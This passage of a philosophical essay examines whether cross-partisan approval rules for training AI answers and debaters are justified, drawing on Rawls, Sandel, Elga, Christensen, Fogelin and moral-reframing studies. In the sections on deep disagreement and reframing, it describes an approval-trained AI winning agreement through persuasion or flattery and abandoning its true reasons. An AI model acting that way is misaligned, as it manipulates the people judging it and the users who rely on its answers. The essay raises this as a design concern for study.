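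### Reasons that others could accept

The best-known argument for seeking wide agreement in politics tries to avoid choosing between these accounts. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) starts from the fact that free societies produce many reasonable but incompatible religious and moral outlooks. The law binds people of every outlook, and most of them never leave the society they were born into. So Rawls argues that when basic rights are at stake, those who hold power should give reasons that other citizens could accept. He calls such reasoning *public reason*.

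Rawls's test is the *criterion of reciprocity*. Anyone who proposes terms must believe that the other citizens could reasonably agree to them as free and equal people who are not being dominated or manipulated. His example is Michael Servetus, whom the authorities in John Calvin's Geneva burned for heresy in 1553. Servetus could understand why Calvin wanted him dead, but nobody could expect him, as a free and equal citizen, to accept Calvin's reasons.

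*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* cites Rawls in support of maximum equal approval. It compares the symmetry of this standard to his "veil of ignorance", under which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society and so cannot tailor the rules to suit themselves.

But Rawls asks what people could reasonably accept, while a cross-partisan rule counts what they do accept. A slaveholder's refusal to accept an argument lowers its score under the rule but carries no such weight under Rawls's test. Rawls gives slavery as an example of a practice that no reasons meeting his criterion could justify.

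Rawls's idea also covers much less than the rule does. It applies to judges, officials and candidates discussing constitutional essentials and basic justice, and he expressly excludes the media, so it doesn't cover a note on X or an AI's answer about school vouchers. Even on the questions it covers, a majority can make legitimate law once everyone has reasoned this way, so neither camp has a veto. Rawls therefore gives designers a good reason to train an AI to offer arguments the other camp could accept, but a much weaker reason to require that camp's approval.

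### Slavery in the 1850s

Michael Sandel, reviewing Rawls's book *Political Liberalism* in 1994, objected that setting a moral dispute aside for the sake of agreement is sometimes a mistake, and that whether it is depends on who is right. If a fetus has the moral status that the Catholic Church gives it, he argues, then leaving abortion to each woman's choice is far less reasonable than it would otherwise be. (Sandel himself thinks that the case for abortion rights can be made, but only by arguing about that status.)

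His other example is the 1858 Illinois Senate race between Lincoln and Stephen Douglas. Douglas wanted the federal government to stay neutral on slavery and let the settlers of each territory decide. He said he didn't care whether they voted it up or down, and warned that taking sides risked civil war. Lincoln replied that only someone who saw nothing wrong in slavery could be indifferent to the result.

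A cross-partisan rule could easily have favored Douglas. The table gives invented approval rates for the two positions:

| Position | Northern voters | Southern voters | Enslaved people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery is wrong and must not spread | 60% | 5% | 100% |
| Each territory should decide | 50% | 40% | 0% |

If only the voters count, Douglas's position wins on the lower camp score, 40% to 5%. If enslaved people count as a third camp, the lowest score for Douglas's compromise drops to zero, but Southern voters still keep the lowest score for Lincoln's position at 5%. Lincoln's position would win clearly on the average of the three camps, 55% to 30%.

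The real compromise also lost support. By 1860 many Southern Democrats were demanding federal protection for slavery in the territories. The party split, and Douglas carried only Missouri outright in that year's presidential election.

The choice of judges matters at least as much as the formula. The 1860 census counted nearly four million enslaved people, about 12.6% of the population. Under the 2026 approval study's suggested population threshold for representation, there would have had to be eight sides to guarantee them a place. Designers would also have had to count people who could not vote and who, under the Supreme Court's 1857 *Dred Scott* decision, could not be citizens.

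Rawls faces the same difficulty, because the reasons he asks for are addressed to fellow citizens. Sandel grants that Americans can now reject slavery by appealing to shared ideas of equal citizenship, because the Civil War and the civil rights movement helped to form those ideas. In 1858, however, the Constitution counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when allotting seats in Congress and required the return of people who escaped. Sandel concludes that anyone relying on the political culture of the time would have struggled to explain why Lincoln was right. Rawls's criterion does rule out slavery if enslaved people count as free and equal, but that was part of the dispute, so choosing who judges the arguments already answers some of the moral question.

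The same choice arises today in a less extreme form. The 2026 approval study covered immigration but recruited participants only in the United States, so people hoping to immigrate had no say in which answers counted as balanced.

### Whether opponents deserve equal weight

Another defense of equal weighting treats disagreement as evidence. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, imagines that you and a friend are judging a horse race. Before it starts, you think she is as good a judge as you are. You then see Horse A win and she sees Horse B win. Elga argues that you should think the two of you are equally likely to be right. If you were entitled to be 70% confident in your own verdict every time you disagreed, after many races you could conclude that you were the better judge without ever checking a result.

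Elga treats political disagreement differently. He describes Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants, and what part rights play in ethics. Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these. So even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be mistaken and doesn't have to give Beth's opinion equal weight. If Beth has been wrong often enough, her disagreement should even make Ann more confident.

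One could object that Ann is assuming she is right about everything else, and that perhaps she should treat the whole group of questions as one large dispute. Elga replies that Ann would then have to set aside so much of her moral outlook that she would have no definite opinion left about how reliable Beth is, so his principle gives no verdict. But if the two agreed on most things and differed only on abortion and a few related questions, Ann should give Beth's view significant weight.

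Beth can reason the same way about Ann, so the argument is of little use to someone designing a rule. A designer who shares Ann's outlook would discount camp B on abortion, and one who shares Beth's would discount camp A. Equal weighting may be the only arrangement both would tolerate, but that is a reason based on fairness and doesn't show that the camps are equally reliable.

Christensen thinks we should lower our confidence whenever we have strong reasons, independent of the dispute, to think that our opponents are as well informed as we are and as likely to reason correctly. He argues that the case for this is often stronger when large groups disagree, because you might suspect that one friend who contradicts you is drunk or joking, but you can't plausibly suspect that of everyone on the other side. If able people argue for years without converging, their shared methods are also probably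 unreliable.

His main example is philosophy, where people who oppose him on one question often side with him on another, so he can't regard his allies as an unusually capable group. This argument fits political camps less well, because their members tend to take the same side on many questions. But members of camps defined by views on a single issue, as in the 2026 approval study, often disagree on other issues, so those camps may have a better claim to equal weight than Democrats and Republicans do.

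Christensen also thinks a group has to earn this respect. He doesn't lower his confidence in evolution because many Americans reject it, since some of them deny that science has any authority where it conflicts with scripture, and he has no independent reason to think their method is reliable. His view doesn't support a rule that gives a camp half the weight simply because it exists.

Even where opponents do deserve equal weight, a compromise answer doesn't follow. *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) popularized a case in which two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill. One gets $43 each and the other $45. Christensen says that each should now consider the two answers about equally likely. Neither has any reason to believe $44, though it might be the figure both would most readily accept. Similarly, someone unsure which camp is right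 about slavery would have no reason to conclude that each territory should decide.

### Disagreements about first principles

Some disputes may leave the two sides with too little in common to argue at all. Fogelin (1985) argues in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* that people in an ordinary argument share many background beliefs and a way to settle the point. Two baseball fans who disagree about who hit more triples last year can look it up. In a *deep disagreement*, the principles people normally argue from are themselves in conflict.

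Fogelin's example is affirmative action quotas. Opponents object that quotas help some people who never suffered from prejudice and burden others who never gained from it. Supporters reply that white Americans as a group wronged Black Americans as a group. Both sides could agree on all the history and statistics and still disagree about quotas, because they differ over whether groups, as well as individuals, can have moral claims. Fogelin sees no way to decide between them and concludes that such disagreements are "not subject to rational resolution."

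Other philosophers think Fogelin goes too far. Wright separates the modest claim that argument can't settle some disputes from the stronger claim that no rational process can. Feldman (2005) rejects Fogelin's conclusion in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, arguing that people can also resolve a disagreement rationally by suspending judgment. But if two judges both ended a debate undecided, a cross-partisan rule would count their reasonable response as a failure because they endorsed nothing.

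AI debate is supposed to narrow a dispute until the judge can check the last step. A debate about quotas could narrow to whether groups have moral claims, which a judge can't check the way one checks whether a number is prime. Judges would probably fall back on the view of their camp. Fogelin, quoting Ludwig Wittgenstein, writes that persuasion begins where reasons end. An AI trained on approval gets the same reward whether it wins that approval with reasons or with persuasion.

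### Arguing from the other side's values

One way to persuade a hostile camp is *moral reframing*, arguing for a position from values that the other side holds. The psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found in 2013 that conservatives expressed more support for environmental protection after reading that pollution contaminates something pure than after reading about the harm it does. In 2015 they reported similar results on other subjects. Conservatives supported same-sex marriage more when the argument was that gay couples are proud and patriotic Americans, and liberals supported military spending more when the argument was that the military helps poor people rise.

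Other experiments have found comparable shifts. In 2016, Christopher Wolsko and colleagues reported one using patriotic messages about climate change, and Jan Voelkel and Willer later found that a presidential candidate gained support by presenting progressive economic policies in terms of family and tradition. Most of these experiments measured opinions right after people read one message that nobody rebutted. In a debate, the opponent could point out that the argument was chosen to flatter the judge.

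The shift would have to be large to change a score under the bridging algorithm. Suppose opinions in camp B follow a bell curve and 20% of its members approve of an argument. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call small, would raise approval to 26%, and a medium effect of 0.5 would raise it to 37%. In the earlier worked example, an argument with 90% approval in camp A needed 50% in camp B, which would take a shift of 0.84 standard deviations. That is about the size of the effects in the AI conversations about conspiracy theories. The calculation also assumes the new wording loses no approval in camp A.

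Reframing an argument can be honest. Most positions have several good reasons behind them, and a speaker may fairly choose one that the listener already accepts. Lincoln's argument about skin color, for example, began with the slaveholder's own unwillingness to be a slave and led to the reason that mattered, that enslaved people had the same claim to freedom as he did.

It can also replace the original reason with one that supports much less. One of Feinberg and Willer's arguments for universal health care was that uninsured people spread disease. Someone persuaded by that argument has a reason to pay to treat tuberculosis, but not a stranger's broken hip.

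In the 1850s, an argument had to appeal to white Southerners' interests to have any hope of winning their approval. In *The Impending Crisis of the South* (1857), the North Carolinian Hinton Rowan Helper used census figures to argue that slavery kept non-slaveholding white people poor. Southern authorities suppressed the book anyway. A debater that needed approval from both camps would have learned to argue like Helper and to drop the claim that enslaved people had rights.

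In 1857, about three-quarters of Oregon's voters rejected slavery, and in a separate vote nearly nine in ten chose to bar free Black people from living there. Many who wanted to keep slavery out did not believe that Black people were their equals. A rule that scored only the vote on slavery would have counted the result as a moral success.

Designers could test for this by asking judges about a related case after the debate. If people who accept an argument against slavery also oppose excluding free Black people, they have probably accepted the original reason. Writing quality would be a poor guide. When Carro and colleagues had an AI model compare arguments about moral dilemmas, it rated arguments more highly when the debaters were arguing against their usual view, particularly for clarity and relevance.

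### Splitting a mixed question

Most political questions combine facts and values, and one score for the whole answer hides which part the judges disliked. Elga uses the claim that the death penalty significantly deterred crime in Texas in the 1980s as an example of a factual dispute. Someone who asks an AI whether Texas should keep the death penalty is asking about that and several other things:

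| Part of the question | What should decide the score |
|---|---|
| Does the death penalty deter murder? | Accuracy |
| Do courts sentence innocent people to death? | Accuracy |
| If deterrence is its only justification, does the evidence justify it? | Whether the conclusion follows |
| Do murderers deserve to die? | Whether each camp finds its view fairly presented |

The best-supported answer on whether the death penalty deters murder will disappoint both camps. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2012 that existing studies could not show whether capital punishment raises, lowers or has no effect on murder rates. An accuracy score should therefore reward a debater for saying that the effect is unknown, which isn't false balance here. The evidence on wrongful convictions is clearer. A 2014 study estimated that at least 4% of people sentenced to death in the United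 States are innocent, a finding more welcome to opponents of the death penalty.

The third row connects the facts to the values, and people can check it without agreeing on either. If deterrence is the only justification for executions, then the evidence is too weak to support them. Someone who thinks murderers deserve to die can accept this and still support the death penalty. Debaters can often turn part of a moral dispute into conditional statements like this one, which leaves a smaller disagreement for the camps to judge.

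The endorsement rule should apply only to that remaining part, and it should score how fairly the answer presents each view, not which view wins. Raters may still mark down a fair account of the moral arguments because they disliked the factual paragraph about innocent prisoners. To prevent this, designers could write the factual paragraphs first, check them, and keep them identical in every draft. Any difference in approval between drafts would then come from the moral paragraphs.

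Fogelin points out that people can agree on when a fetus's heartbeat begins and when it could survive outside the womb, and still disagree about abortion. An accuracy score could correct errors about these facts, but the camps would still have to judge nearly all of the dispute.

The record is also not always a safe basis for the factual score. The 1840 census reported far more insanity among free Black people in the North than among enslaved people in the South, and defenders of slavery cited it as proof that freedom was harmful. The Massachusetts physician Edward Jarvis showed that the census had listed insane Black residents in towns where no Black people lived, but John C. Calhoun, then secretary of state, was still using the figures to defend slavery in 1844. An accuracy grader would have rewarded the false claim if it had relied on the official figures without checking them against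 the towns' populations.
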